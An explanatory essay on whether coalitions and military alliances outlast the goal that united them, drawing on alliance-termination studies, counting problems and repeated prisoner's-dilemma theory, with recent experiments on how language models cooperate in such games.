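# Do Coalitions Built on One Shared Goal Survive Its Achievement?

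## What counts as a coalition outlasting its goal

A coalition is a group of separate actors who coordinate to achieve a stated aim while keeping their own interests. States form coalitions to win wars, parties form them to bring down governments, and campaign groups form them to pass or block laws. The members may agree on very little beyond that aim. Coalitions have fared very differently after achieving their aims.

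In 1912 Bulgaria, Serbia and Greece joined in the Balkan League to fight the Ottoman Empire. They had won by May 1913, and by that summer they were at war with one another. The members of the North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO), by contrast, allied against the Soviet Union in 1949 and were still allies thirty years after the Cold War ended. The average alliance lasts about eleven years, according to *American Alliances and the Long Peace*, an essay in the Georgetown Journal of International Affairs. NATO may not be permanent, however, and Engelsberg Ideas' *Regime change and the breaking of alliances* describes it as in crisis.

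An alliance is a coalition between states based on a promise of military cooperation. Scholars disagree about whether that promise must be written. The political scientist Stephen Walt (1997), in *Why Alliances Endure or Collapse*, counts informal commitments too, because states often help each other a good deal without a treaty and a treaty is weak evidence of how committed its members are. Leeds and Savun (2006), in *Premature Alliance Termination*, require a formal agreement, and Poast and Dancy (2026) treat the written form as central. Requiring a written agreement makes endings easier to study, because a treaty has a signing date and often an expiry date, so an observer can tell whether it ran out or somebody broke it.

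The coalitions considered here have one narrow goal that all the members share, while they disagree about most other things or don't much care about them. A rough test is to ask what the members would still have reason to do together without that goal. Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union in the Second World War, which Walt gives as an example of a purely expedient alliance, had little other reason to work together.

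### Three ways for it to end

A coalition that achieves its goal can lapse, renew itself or fall out. It lapses if it ends by completion or expiry, without hostility between the members. It renews itself if the members continue together with a new or wider purpose. It falls out if the members come to oppose one another, in anything from joining rival alignments to war. Only renewal counts as outlasting the goal, and it requires the members to be coordinating on something, not just keeping a name and a headquarters.

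The coalition that drove Iraq out of Kuwait in 1991 mostly lapsed afterwards. In *Wartime Alliances versus Coalition Warfare*, Weitsman (2010) counts almost 50 countries that contributed in some way, 38 of which supplied nearly 800,000 troops between them. The members included Syria and the United States, which were rarely on the same side. Most members went home once Iraqi forces had left Kuwait, but the United States, Britain and, for some years, France went on to patrol the skies over parts of Iraq. A coalition can therefore end differently for different members, so it is often more accurate to ask about pairs of partners than about the whole.

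A coalition that lapses because its work is done has not failed. Weitsman defines a coalition as an ad hoc understanding that states make for a specific mission and that dissolves when the mission is complete, whereas the members of an alliance usually expect it to outlast any one war. Leeds and Savun list several drawbacks of staying together: the upkeep of joint bodies, the loss of freedom in foreign policy, and the risk of having to choose between fighting a partner's war and deserting the partner. Members who accept these burdens after the reason for them has gone may be making a mistake, a possibility Walt allows for when he notes that alliances sometimes survive as liabilities.

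Leeds and Savun also show that many alliances end without a violation. Of the 304 alliances they studied, all between pairs of states and signed between 1816 and 1989, only 34% ended in violation. Another 16% ended because they had fulfilled their purpose and the members did not renew them, 25% because the members replaced them with a new agreement, and 11% because an outside power conquered a member.

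Walt does not always distinguish alliances that end after serving their purpose from those that collapse into war. To show that alliances made for attack are fragile, he cites both the Balkan League, whose members went on to fight each other, and Prussia's 1866 alliance with Italy, which lasted only a few weeks. But Prussia and Italy did not fight each other afterward. Italy gained Venetia from the war, and in 1882 it allied with the new German Empire.

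Cases are harder to classify when former partners come into conflict long after their coalition ends. Britain and Japan agreed to dissolve their 1902 alliance after the First World War, and The National Interest's *How Do Alliances End?* gives them as an example of allies who disband without either victory or defeat. They went to war with each other in December 1941. One could call that a lapse followed by a separate conflict, or a falling-out that took twenty years. No rule settles such cases, but the longer the gap, the more else has happened, and the weaker the grounds for blaming the conflict on the end of the partnership.

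### Goals that finish and goals that need keeping up

Some goals are achieved once, such as making an army surrender or getting a law repealed, and the coalition's members then have what they joined for. Other goals have to be maintained, because success one year does not secure the next. Deterring an attacker is the standard example, and preventing the development of a technology is another.

Walt draws a similar distinction between offensive and defensive alliances. States form an offensive alliance to attack a specific target. He argues that these alliances are generally more fragile because, once the target is defeated, the members lose their motive for cooperating and are likely to quarrel over the spoils. A defensive alliance has no such end point, since it succeeds for as long as its members are not attacked.

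"After the goal" therefore means different things in the two cases. For a war or a repeal, it starts on a particular date. Deterrence has no such date while the danger lasts, so "after" can only mean that the danger has gone or that the members have stopped believing in it. Members may well disagree about which has happened. If no attack comes, the alliance may have deterred it or nobody may have been planning one, so members who want to leave and those who want to stay can cite the same quiet years as evidence.

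This also makes it hard to see when a continuing effort has ended. Walt compares an ageing alliance to Oscar Wilde's picture of Dorian Gray, because ministers keep meeting and issuing communiqués on schedule while the members' interests drift apart. The members may learn how far apart they are only when one of them calls for help. A coalition that has achieved its goal rarely has this problem, because its members have to decide what to do next.

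The line between the two sorts of goal can shift. A beaten enemy can recover and a later parliament can pass the old law again, so members who thought they had finished may have to defend what they won. The powers that defeated Napoleon stayed allied after 1815 partly because France might recover.

### Compared with what?

Relations during the shared struggle are a misleading baseline for judging how well partners get along after they succeed. Partners in a war are often on better terms than at any other time, because they set aside other quarrels to face a common danger. Almost any later relationship looks like a decline by comparison.

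Suppose relations between two states could be scored from 0 to 10, and take as invented scores 3 before they joined forces, 8 during the war and 5 afterwards. A historian who begins with the coalition will describe a three-point decline, while one who begins ten years earlier will describe a two-point improvement. Neither comparison measures the coalition's effect, because that depends on where relations would have stood at the later date if the two states had never joined forces, which nobody can observe.

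Austria and Prussia show why relations before an alliance matter. They invaded Denmark together in January 1864, took the duchies of Schleswig, Holstein and Lauenburg from it that October, divided Schleswig and Holstein between them in August 1865, and were at war with each other in 1866. Walt had cited them in earlier work as a prominent example of victors who break apart. Davis, in *Victims of Success?*, a report for a NATO research fellowship, objects that the two were already rivals over the terms on which Germany would unite, and that the quarrel over the duchies stood in for this older one. He seems to be right about the rivalry, but the two still fell out, since open war was worse than their relations either before 1864 or during the alliance. The earlier rivalry does change the explanation for the war, because victory over Denmark gave them an occasion to fight, but most of the reason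 already existed.

The Second World War raises the same difficulty on a larger scale. Wolford, in *The Politics of Military Coalitions*, traces the wars in Korea and Vietnam to rivalries that formed as the victorious coalition broke up. But hostility predated the coalition. British and American troops had landed in Russia during its civil war, and Washington did not recognise the Soviet government until 1933. The allies were also less united during the war than people tend to remember. Soviet forces fought no meaningful battles alongside American and British troops, as an article in Military Strategy Magazine points out, and Walt notes that American leaders had to turn Stalin from a bloodthirsty tyrant into "Uncle Joe" for the sake of solidarity. Relations did worsen dangerously after 1945, but the decline looks steeper when measured against the image of friendship that governments had promoted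 because they needed it.

### Walt's account of why alliances end or last

Much of the later work on how alliances end builds on Walt's article or disputes it. He assumes that a state must give up something to be a member, usually part of its freedom of action, so governments will be reluctant to accept this loss once the alliance stops being useful. Most of his causes of collapse are ways an alliance can stop being useful.

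Walt considers a change in the threat the most important reason alliances end. How threatening a state looks depends on its relative power, its nearness, its capacity to attack and what others believe it intends. If the enemy becomes much weaker, the allies need each other less, which is how Walt explains why wartime alliances usually dissolve after victory. If one member grows much stronger, it needs its partners less, and they may begin to see it as a threat. An alliance can also weaken without any change in power, for example when the allies decide that their adversary is less warlike than they had thought.

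Even if the threat stays the same, members may find other ways to defend themselves. Their own forces may grow, or new weapons may make attack harder. Some experts expected nuclear weapons to make great-power alliances obsolete for this reason, but Walt calls this view exaggerated.

Members may also abandon an alliance because they doubt their partners. They may conclude that the alliance is too weak to win, as Spain and Prussia did when they left the First Coalition against revolutionary France after the French victories of 1794 and 1795. Or they may think their partners are strong enough but unwilling to help. Walt expects this suspicion to be worse between allies that are far apart, since a threat to one may not threaten the other, and between allies of very unequal strength, since the weaker may suspect that they don't matter much to the stronger.

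Finally, domestic change can weaken an alliance. Politicians can gain by attacking an alliance that voters find unfair or humiliating. Walt's examples include New Zealand, whose government in the mid-1980s refused entry to American warships unless the United States certified that they carried no nuclear weapons. He adds that this is more common where a country loses little by leaving, and New Zealand could expect the United States to stay in the Pacific anyway. A revolution is more drastic, because the new rulers seldom feel bound by the promises of those they overthrew. Allies can ignore ideological differences in an emergency, but these differences matter again when it is over. A shared ideology can also divide allies if it requires a single centre of authority, as international communism did, because its adherents quarrel over who should lead.

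Walt contrasts these with the factors that keep an alliance going after its original reason has gone. A dominant member can hold it together by paying more than its share or by punishing disloyal members, provided that it still wants the allies and is much stronger than they are, though the expense tends to reduce that strength. A state with many commitments may keep a useless one so that its other allies do not doubt its commitment to them. Domestic interest groups may profit from the alliance. Permanent staffs and shared facilities give some people a career in the alliance and give governments something worth keeping. Members may also share political values or, much more rarely, come to see themselves as one community, in which case they think less in terms of separate national interests.

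Walt set out to list the causes of alliance collapse and survival, and his list is hard to improve on. It is less useful for prediction because he doesn't weight the causes, so a reader can use them to explain almost any outcome after the event. He forecast that the Cold War alliances would face growing strain and eventually dissolve, but he gave no date, so no number of further years could prove him wrong. He also pays much less attention to whether members part as friends or enemies than to whether the alliance holds.

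Leeds and Savun accept Walt's general framework but call his evidence anecdotal, and they test a version of the framework statistically. They reason that governments thought each alliance worth having when they signed it, so they look for what has changed since. They count an alliance as ending early if a breach or renegotiation ends it before its agreed conclusion. They find that this is more likely after shifts in a member's power, changes in its internal politics, changes in the outside threat, or a new alliance with another state. This is good support for Walt on the alliances the study covers, but it excludes those that ended because they had fulfilled their purpose.

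## How often alliances and wartime coalitions break up after success

Published counts of how often partners turn on each other range from one case in five to nearly half. *Collective Deterrence in the Shadow of Shifting Power* (Phillips and Wolford 2021) reports the highest, finding that at least two members later fought each other in 12 of the 26 coalitions that have won wars since 1815. Leeds and Savun found that 34% of the alliances they studied ended in violation. Davis examined five great-power coalitions and found clear evidence in only one that former allies had balanced against each other, meaning that they had built up forces or found new allies to hold each other in check. The studies count different events in different groups of states, so their figures conflict less than they seem to.

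### Wars between former winners

Phillips and Wolford count a coalition among their 12 only if members later went to war with each other. The United States and the Soviet Union were enemies for more than forty years without openly fighting each other, so their rivalry alone would not qualify. One warring pair is enough, even in a large coalition whose other members get on well. The count also depends on how much time has passed, since a coalition that won in 1815 has had two centuries in which two of its members might fight, while one that won in 1991 has had a few decades.

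Such a count also depends on who took part in each war and who won. Researchers often take this information from a standard list of wars between states, kept by the Correlates of War project. *A Revised Look at Interstate Wars, 1816–2007* checked the list's 95 wars against the project's own criteria and found that more than 30% needed a correction to whether the war took place at all, who fought in it, who started it or how it ended. Reclassifying just one of the 26 winning coalitions moves the result by about four percentage points. Chance also makes the rate uncertain. If the 26 are treated as a sample of the coalitions that history might have produced, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 29% to 65%.

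Phillips and Wolford use the count mainly to introduce the question of why some winning coalitions last and others don't. They explain the difference by shifts of power between the members and the strength of the defeated side. At 12 in 26, wars between former winners are common enough to need explaining, but the count doesn't show that any given pair of winners is likely to fight.

### How treaties end

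Leeds and Savun recorded which of four ways each alliance treaty ended, whether or not the allies had won anything or even fought. The figures below come from their June 2006 manuscript, the year before the article appeared.

| How the alliance ended | Number | Share | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fulfilment | 47 | 16% | 7.9 years |
| A member lost its independence | 33 | 11% | 11.2 years |
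| Violation | 105 | 34% | 8.8 years |
| Renegotiation | 75 | 25% | 14.3 years |
| No ending by the close of 2001 | 44 | 15% | – |

The last row includes 27 alliances still in force and 17 that their members had replaced with a new treaty with the same main promises. Without those 44, violations make up 40% of endings. The manuscript gives an overall average length of 9.3 years, but weighting the four averages by their numbers of cases gives about 10.6, so at least one of these figures must be wrong.

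"Fulfilment" means that the alliance ended on its scheduled date. The 16% is therefore not a count of successes. It includes alliances whose members had lost interest and let the treaty run out rather than break it, and it leaves out any that met their aim early and then broke up before the scheduled date, since those would count as violations.

"Violation" is also much broader than a falling-out. It covers any breach of a major promise and any withdrawal before the agreed date, so it includes both a government that calmly drops a useless treaty and one that invades its ally, as Germany did when it annexed Austria in 1938. However, Leeds and Savun follow the governments' own position where they can find it. Kenya took no active part in the 1977–78 war between Somalia and Ethiopia, but Kenya and Ethiopia reaffirmed their defence pact afterwards, so the study treats the pact as continuing.

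Renegotiation means that the two states changed what they had promised to do in a war. This can renew an alliance, but in 39 of the 75 cases the new promises were weaker than the old ones, so some of these allies may have been gradually leaving the alliance.

Leeds and Savun use competing-risks analysis to find out what makes each kind of ending more likely. An alliance that ends because an outside power conquers a member can no longer end because a member violates it. Medical researchers have the same problem when they study deaths from heart disease, because some patients die of cancer first. Leeds and Savun follow each alliance year by year and estimate a separate risk for each kind of ending among the alliances still in force. When an alliance ends in one way, it drops out of the calculations for the other endings on that date and counts as having avoided them until then.

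This works only if the alliances that drop out would have faced the same risk as similar alliances that stay in. That is doubtful for alliances that drop out because they were renegotiated. Leeds and Savun suspect that a government with reason to leave is in a good position to get better terms. If so, the renegotiated alliances may be the ones that were closest to breaking.

Leeds and Savun first group violation and renegotiation as "premature" endings and compare conditions in each year with those at signing. The yearly risk of a premature ending was 88% higher if either member's share of world power had changed by more than 10%, and 53% higher if either member's political institutions had changed noticeably. An 88% increase would raise a hypothetical yearly risk of 5% to 9.4%. If a member had just formed an alliance with an outside state, the risk was 226% higher. Leeds and Savun think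 this figure is probably misleading, because some governments look for a new ally when they already want to end the old alliance.

A fall in threat is the factor closest to success, since beating an enemy is one way to make it less dangerous. To measure the threat to each member, Leeds and Savun added up the power of its neighbours and of the world's major powers, leaving out its allies and states with similar foreign policies. A fall of more than 30% for either member raised the alliance's risk of ending prematurely by 62%. But at other cut-offs, the effect was in the same direction and not statistically significant. Leeds and Savun also describe their measure as approximate and probably very noisy.

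Their separate results for violation and renegotiation suggest that allies may respond differently to a fall in threat than to a change in power. The coefficients imply that a change in power raised the risk of violation by about 154% and had no clear effect on renegotiation. A fall in threat raised the risk of renegotiation by about 67% and of violation by about 37%, but only the renegotiation estimate was even weakly significant. The threat estimates would make sense if allies tend to loosen their ties by agreement once a danger recedes, but they are too close together and too uncertain to establish this.

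How an alliance ended also depended on its members and the terms of its treaty. Violation was 55% less likely when the members were democracies and 59% less likely in alliances between a major and a minor power. It was 62% less likely when the treaty also promised cooperation on non-military matters such as trade. Treaties with a fixed term were much more likely to end in renegotiation. Requiring formal ratification did not protect an alliance from violation, though it may have made the terms harder to renegotiate.

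Alliances that required military coordination in peacetime had about twice the risk of violation, although Leeds and Savun had predicted a lower risk because members would be reluctant to waste the investment. They have no firm explanation, but suggest that some ambitious treaties fail before they are fully working, as happened to a 1980 plan for complete military integration between Syria and Libya.

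These findings about treaty terms warrant some caution because governments choose the terms. Friendly states may be both more willing to add trade provisions to a military treaty and less likely to betray each other whatever it contains. Leeds and Savun acknowledge that their study cannot separate this explanation from an effect of the provisions themselves.

They ran the same analysis on alliances that ended in fulfilment. Only changes in political institutions and promises of non-military cooperation made a clear difference. The conditions that lead allies to break a treaty early are thus poor predictors of whether an alliance will run to its scheduled end.

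### Where Bennett's results differ

D. Scott Bennett's *Testing Alternative Models of Alliance Duration* (1997), which covers 1816 to 1984, differs on several of these points. Leeds and Savun report that Bennett found no significant link between a change of regime and the end of an alliance, and no support for a related idea about the changing power of allies and enemies. Nor did he confirm the political scientist James Morrow's earlier finding that alliances between strong and weak states last longer. This last result is compatible with Leeds and Savun's finding that such alliances are less likely to end in violation, because avoiding violation doesn't necessarily mean lasting longer. Violated alliances lasted slightly longer on average than fulfilled ones.

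The other differences may come from how each study measures change. Bennett divided each alliance into five-year periods and looked for changes within them, so he might miss a shift in power spread over twenty years. Leeds and Savun compare each year with the year of signing, so gradual changes add up. Bennett also identified a state's likely enemies by its past armed disputes. Leeds and Savun object that a successful alliance prevents disputes, so a quiet period doesn't show that the danger has gone. Their design seems better, but their result on threat is fragile, and Bennett's failure to find an effect is a reason not to rely on it.

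### Davis's five coalitions

Davis tested the balance-of-power theory of international relations, according to which allies become rivals once they have beaten their common enemy. Following the theory, he counted former allies as having fallen out if they balanced against one another, or if they could not agree on how to divide the spoils because each feared that the other would gain more. He found no disagreements of this kind and only one clear case of balancing, between the United States and the Soviet Union after 1945.

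The table sets his findings beside a much simpler test, whether any two members later went to war.

| Coalition and year of victory | Davis's finding | A later war between members | Years after victory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against Napoleon, 1815 | The members renewed their alliance | Britain and Russia, 1854 | 39 |
| Against Russia in the Crimean War, 1856 | Strains, but no falling-out | France and Austria, 1859 | 3 |
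| Against Denmark, 1864 | No falling-out over the spoils | Austria and Prussia, 1866 | 2 |
| First World War, 1918 | Britain and France disagreed but kept cooperating | Italy against Britain and France, 1940 | 22 |
| Second World War, 1945 | The United States and the Soviet Union fell out | The United States and China, 1950 | 5 |

With no time limit, all five coalitions fail the simpler test. With a limit of ten years, three do, and two of those are open to argument. Austria joined the alliance against Russia in December 1854 and gave it diplomatic support, but did not fight. The Chinese government that sent troops into Korea in 1950 had overthrown the one that had been America's wartime ally. If neither counts as a failure, only the coalition against Denmark fails within ten years. The failure rate for the same five coalitions can therefore be 20%, 60% or 100%, even when everyone agrees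 on what happened.

Davis's criteria look too strict when applied to Austria and Prussia. The two had already divided the duchies, and he blames their war on their older rivalry over Germany, so the case doesn't meet his criterion about spoils. But Prussia allied with Italy against Austria in the year of the war, and states ordinarily balance by finding a new partner against an old one. Davis could reply that Prussia was taking an opportunity to expand, not protecting itself from a threat. In that case, a war between former allies counts as a falling-out only if they fought for the reason the theory gives.

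That rule is reasonable for testing the theory, which proposes a cause for allies' quarrels. It is wrong for measuring how often allies become enemies, because it counts a falling-out only if it has that cause. Davis writes in his conclusion that Prussia and Austria "fell out over the very real question of how to unify Germany." In that ordinary sense, at least two of his five coalitions ended in a falling-out. He also treats the Crimean coalition generously, mentioning the 1859 war between France and Austria only in an endnote.

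His argument about timing is stronger. If a theory predicts that allies will turn on each other at the moment of victory, its supporters can't call a break decades later a delayed effect unless they explain the delay. Britain and Russia cooperated to keep the peace in Europe for much of the period between 1815 and 1854, so it would be odd to describe the Crimean War as the result of their victory over Napoleon. The same objection applies to any count of later wars that has no time limit.

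Davis's choice of cases also limits what we can conclude from the one-in-five figure. He took the cases that balance-of-power theorists cite most often, all of them coalitions of great powers, and he accepts that a fuller test would include smaller states and earlier wars. His five cases do not include the Balkan League, for example.

### Why large coalitions look fragile

Even an agreed definition and time limit would leave a problem with counting by coalition, because a larger coalition has more pairs of members that might fight. A coalition of *n* members contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. Suppose that each pair has the same chance *p* of going to war later, and that what happens to one pair has no effect on any other. The chance that at least one pair fights is then

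1 − (1 − *p*)^(*n*(*n* − 1)/2).

The risk per pair needed to produce a breakup rate of 12 in 26, or 46%, falls as coalitions get larger. It is 46% for two members, who form a single pair; about 10% for four members, who form six pairs; and 1.4% for ten members, who form 45 pairs. If all 26 coalitions had ten members, nearly half could have broken up even though more than 98% of the pairs stayed at peace.

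Even if the risk per pair stays fixed, a later war between members is more likely in a larger coalition because it contains more pairs. At 2% per pair, the chance is 2% for a coalition of two, about 11% for a coalition of four, and about 60% for a coalition of ten. The 38 countries that supplied troops against Iraq in 1991 formed 703 pairs, so a risk of one in a thousand per pair would give about a 50% chance that at least one pair would fight. This increase is not evidence that large coalitions are more quarrelsome.

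Pairs of coalition members are not really independent, as the Balkan League shows. Bulgaria attacked Serbia and Greece in June 1913 because it felt it had gained too little from the first war, according to EBSCO's *Balkan Wars*, and Montenegro, the fourth member, sided with Serbia. Three of the six pairs were at war, all involving Bulgaria. When wars cluster like this, they affect fewer coalitions than the same number of independent wars would. A 46% rate would therefore imply a higher average risk per pair than the 10% or 1.4% in the example.

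A better method would be to count every pair of winners and follow each for the same period, say twenty years. Three of the Balkan League's six pairs would then count as having gone to war, as would the single pair of Austria and Prussia, whereas in a count by coalition both are simply broken. Leeds and Savun largely avoid this problem because they study only two-member alliances, but this excludes NATO.

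### The missing comparison

Even a perfect count of pairs would not show that winning a war together makes states more likely to fight each other. That would also require knowing how often similar states fight each other when they haven't won a war together.

The states that form wartime coalitions are not typical. They often include major powers and neighbouring states, which, as Leeds and Savun note, are involved in most conflicts. Bulgaria, Serbia and Greece were neighbours with claims on the same territory, and would have had reasons to fight even if they had never formed a league. Coalition partners should therefore be compared with pairs of states that were similar in power, distance apart and history of disputes, but did not become partners.

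Suppose, again with invented figures, that 10% of winning pairs go to war with each other within twenty years. If 3% of comparable pairs do, something about the partnership or its victory may have made war more likely. If the comparable rate is also 10%, the coalition made no apparent difference, and if it is 15%, fighting on the same side may have made war between the partners less likely. The 12-in-26 figure is compatible with all three. Phillips and Wolford compare winning coalitions with one another, which can show why some are more fragile than others but not whether victory itself makes coalitions more fragile.

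Isolating the effect of victory also requires comparing winning coalitions with losing ones. This comparison is flawed because defeat can leave a state unable to fight anyone. Germany and Austria-Hungary lost the First World War together and never fought each other afterwards, but Austria-Hungary had ceased to exist. Coalitions whose wars ended in a draw would make a fairer comparison, since their members usually survive with their armies intact and have little to divide. However, there may be too few such coalitions to give a clear answer.

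## How the prospect of an end weakens cooperation

Game theory gives one reason why success itself might change how coalition partners treat each other. Partners keep their promises partly because they expect to need each other later, and they may have less reason to expect this when the coalition is about to meet its goal. Counts of broken coalitions cannot show whether success has this effect.

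### When it pays to keep a promise

Suppose two states are at war with the same enemy, and each must decide every month whether to send the troops it promised. Each would rather hold its troops back whatever the other does, because it saves lives and money and still benefits from any troops the other sends. But if both hold back, they end up worse off than if both had kept their word. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

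A common scoring of the prisoner's dilemma gives each side 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheat gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Cheating therefore earns more whether the partner cooperates (5 rather than 3) or cheats (1 rather than 0). If the two meet only once, self-interest leads both to cheat and get 1 point each, though they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

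If the two players meet repeatedly, each can punish the other for cheating, and the harshest punishment is to stop cooperating for good. Whether that threat deters cheating depends on three quantities. The first, *g*, is the one-off gain from cheating a partner who cooperates, here 5 − 3 = 2. The second, *b*, is how much more each player gets per round when both cooperate than when both cheat, here 3 − 1 = 2. The third, *w*, is the weight of the next round compared with this one, which political scientists often call the shadow of the future. It equals a player's patience multiplied by the chance that there will be a next round. A state that values next month 95% as much as this month, and sees an 80% chance that the alliance will still exist, has a *w* of 0.76.

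A player who cheats gains *g* now and loses *b* in every later round. The next round counts for *w*, the one after that for *w*², and so on, so the total loss is

*bw* + *bw*² + *bw*³ + … = *bw*/(1 − *w*).

Cooperation pays if this loss is at least as large as *g*. Multiplying both sides of *g* ≤ *bw*/(1 − *w*) by (1 − *w*) gives *g* − *gw* ≤ *bw*, and therefore

*w* ≥ *g*/(*g* + *b*).

With *g* = 2 and *b* = 2, the threshold is 0.5. If the partners then meet their goal and the benefit of continuing to cooperate falls from 2 to 0.5 per round, the threshold rises to 2/2.5 = 0.8. Two partners with a *w* of 0.7 had good reason to keep their promises before the victory but not after it, although they are equally patient and just as likely to meet again.

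This assumes that the temptation to cheat, *g*, stays the same. Only the ratio of *g* to *b* matters, so if *g* also fell to 0.5, the threshold would stay at 0.5. Success therefore threatens a coalition most when it removes the reason to cooperate but not the temptation to cheat.

The prospect of success can also weaken cooperation before the goal is met. Suppose wartime partners expect to separate after victory whatever happens. The chance of a next round is then the chance that the war continues. If their patience is 0.95 and that chance is 90%, *w* is 0.855. When victory looks close and the chance falls to 50%, *w* drops to 0.475, below the threshold of 0.5, even though each round of cooperation is worth as much as before.

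Partners may fail to cooperate even when the chance of another round is above the threshold. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves that players can sustain cooperation if that chance is high enough, but notes that mutual cheating also remains stable, because a player who expects the other to cheat gains nothing by cooperating. In *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), 234 participants played repeated games with an 80% chance of another round, most of them against the AI model GPT-5.2. The payoffs were 37, 30, 17 and 0, which put the threshold at 7/20, or 35%, far below the actual chance. Yet participants who could not communicate with the AI cooperated in only 49% of rounds. A single exchange of messages before the first round raised this to 84%.

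The formula also assumes that players notice cheating, and a long future does little to sustain cooperation if nobody learns who cheated. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026), language models played a giving game in which how players fared depended on what others knew of their past conduct. Without gossip, every reasoning model consistently refused to give, even when the game had no fixed end. When the models could gossip publicly, all of them gave at least sometimes.

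### Linking a second issue

Partners whose original goal no longer holds them together may still have other matters to cooperate on. Issue linkage means tying cooperation on one matter to cooperation on another, so that a partner who cheats on either loses both. Suppose the two states also trade, and that a state gains 1 point once by cheating on the trade agreement, or 1 point per round by keeping it.

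| Arrangement | *g* | *b* | Threshold | If *w* = 0.7 | If *w* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military cooperation after victory | 2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | Fails | Fails |
| Trade alone | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | Holds | Holds |
| Both, linked | 3 | 1.5 | 0.67 | Holds | Fails |

If the issues are linked, a partner who intends to cheat may as well cheat on both, so the gains from cheating add up to 3 and the benefits of cooperation to 1.5 per round. At *w* = 0.7, all later rounds together count for 0.7/0.3, or 2.33 times as much as the present one. Future trade is then worth 2.33 points and cheating on it gains only 1, a surplus of 1.33. Military cooperation falls 0.83 points short. The surplus from trade exceeds that shortfall, so these partners keep up their military cooperation only if they link the issues.

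In the last column, where *w* = 0.6, trade would have survived by itself, but the surplus is too small to save the military side, so linking the two makes trade fail as well. Partners should therefore be wary of tying a healthy arrangement to one that is already failing.

Leeds and Savun's result on military treaties that also promised non-military cooperation fits this argument, but friendlier states may simply be more likely to sign such treaties.

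### When everyone knows the last round

The calculation so far assumed that there might always be another round. A known last round changes the result. Suppose both players know they will play exactly ten times. In round ten, neither can punish the other later, so both cheat. Both therefore expect cheating in round ten whatever they do in round nine, so the threat of it deters neither of them, and they cheat in round nine too. The same reasoning applies to round eight, and so on back to round one. Game theorists call this backward induction. It predicts no cooperation, however many rounds there are, as long as the number is fixed and both players know it.

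This argument fails if every round might be followed by another, because there is no final round from which to start. The threshold formula then applies again. But if the partners know that the game cannot go beyond round fifteen, they can reason backward from there, even if it will probably stop sooner. In theory, then, a treaty that expires on a fixed date is more fragile than one that either side might end at any time.

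The effect of an approaching end depends on what the players know about it, and researchers can get this wrong. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) corrects its own first version, which had judged language models' cooperation against the prediction for a known end. Every game lasted 15 rounds, but the prompts did not mention this. The models cooperated about 89% to 95% of the time through the last round, which would contradict backward induction only if they had known the end was coming.

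### Why cooperation rarely unravels completely

People rarely behave as backward induction predicts. In 1982, the economists David Kreps, Paul Milgrom, John Roberts and Robert Wilson offered an explanation that works even if everyone is rational. Each player only has to suspect that the other might be a reciprocator, someone who cooperates at first and then copies the partner's last move. A calculating player then has a reason to cooperate for most of the game, because cheating early would lead a reciprocator to cheat in return.

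Suppose two players, using the standard scores, have cooperated through the first eight of ten rounds. A calculating player who cheats in round nine gets 5 points, then 1 in round ten because the partner will cheat too, for a total of 6. A player who waits until round ten to cheat gets 3 points in round nine, then 5 against a reciprocator or 1 against another calculating player. If the two kinds of partner are equally likely, the last round is worth 3 on average and the total is again 6, so waiting is better whenever a reciprocator is more likely than that. When a reciprocator is less likely, cheating starts earlier, but Kreps and his co-authors showed that the number of rounds affected has a limit that does not grow with the length of the game. A long partnership can therefore be cooperative for most of its life even if both sides know when it will end.

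Laboratory experiments suggest that a known end weakens cooperation without completely unravelling it. In 1986, Reinhard Selten and Rolf Stoecker had people play 25 games of ten rounds each, with a new partner every time. Experienced players usually cooperated until shortly before the end, but they began to defect earlier as they learned to expect defection. To test whether this drift would eventually destroy cooperation, Mao and colleagues (2017) had 94 people play up to 400 ten-round games over twenty weekdays. The first defection came earlier for several days, but its timing stabilised after about a week. Roughly 40% of the players kept cooperating until their partner defected, even when this lost them points. *SODE* (2026), a study of language-model agents, cites this experiment as evidence that such people can slow the collapse of cooperation.

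Even in the final round, people still cooperate about 10% to 20% of the time, according to *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026). So a known end weakens cooperation, but mostly near the end. Governments may behave differently from volunteers playing for small sums, since they have more at stake and more time to plan.

### Experiments with language models

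Researchers have also run these games between language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. This lets them change only the expected end and repeat the game thousands of times. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) ran tournaments with the 5, 3, 1 and 0 scores. All but the last tournament began with 24 players, some language models and the rest simple programs, such as one that copies its opponent's last move. Successful players became more numerous from one phase to the next. The prompts stated the chance that the game would end after each round and told the models to maximise their total score, so *w* is the chance of another round. The table shows the share of moves in which the more advanced models cooperated.

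| Chance of ending after each round | *w* | Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash | OpenAI's GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 85.2% | 87.6% |
| 25% | 0.75 | 76.8% | 87.1% |
| 75% | 0.25 | 2.2% | 95.7% |

The threshold for these scores is 0.5, so only the 75% condition falls below it. Gemini's cooperation collapsed in that condition, as the theory predicts. GPT-4o mini became more cooperative there, although it had the least reason to cooperate, and other players drove it out of the tournament by the third phase. But Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, and the mix of opponents changed during each one. GPT-4o mini made just 194 moves in the 75% condition before it was eliminated.

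A description of OpenAI's models as trusting and Google's as ruthless was out of date within a year. In a later study of 25 models, Affonso found that cooperation among OpenAI's smallest models fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, while Google's rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% for Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-4o mini's rate also differed widely between the two studies, so the set-up matters as well as the model.

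Tewolde and colleagues tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and some less capable models. The newer models nearly always cheated when they met only once. Repeating the games with an 80% chance of another round raised average scores from 7% to 59%, on a scale where 0% is universal cheating and 100% is full cooperation. Changing that chance to 70% or 90% in the prisoner's dilemma made no real difference. All three chances were above 50%, the threshold for cooperation with the payoffs used, so this result doesn't show that the models ignore the future. A fair test would include chances on both sides of the threshold. Earlier studies did report that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 barely responded to the chance of another round, which Anwar and Georgalos describe as the strongest influence on human cooperation in repeated games.

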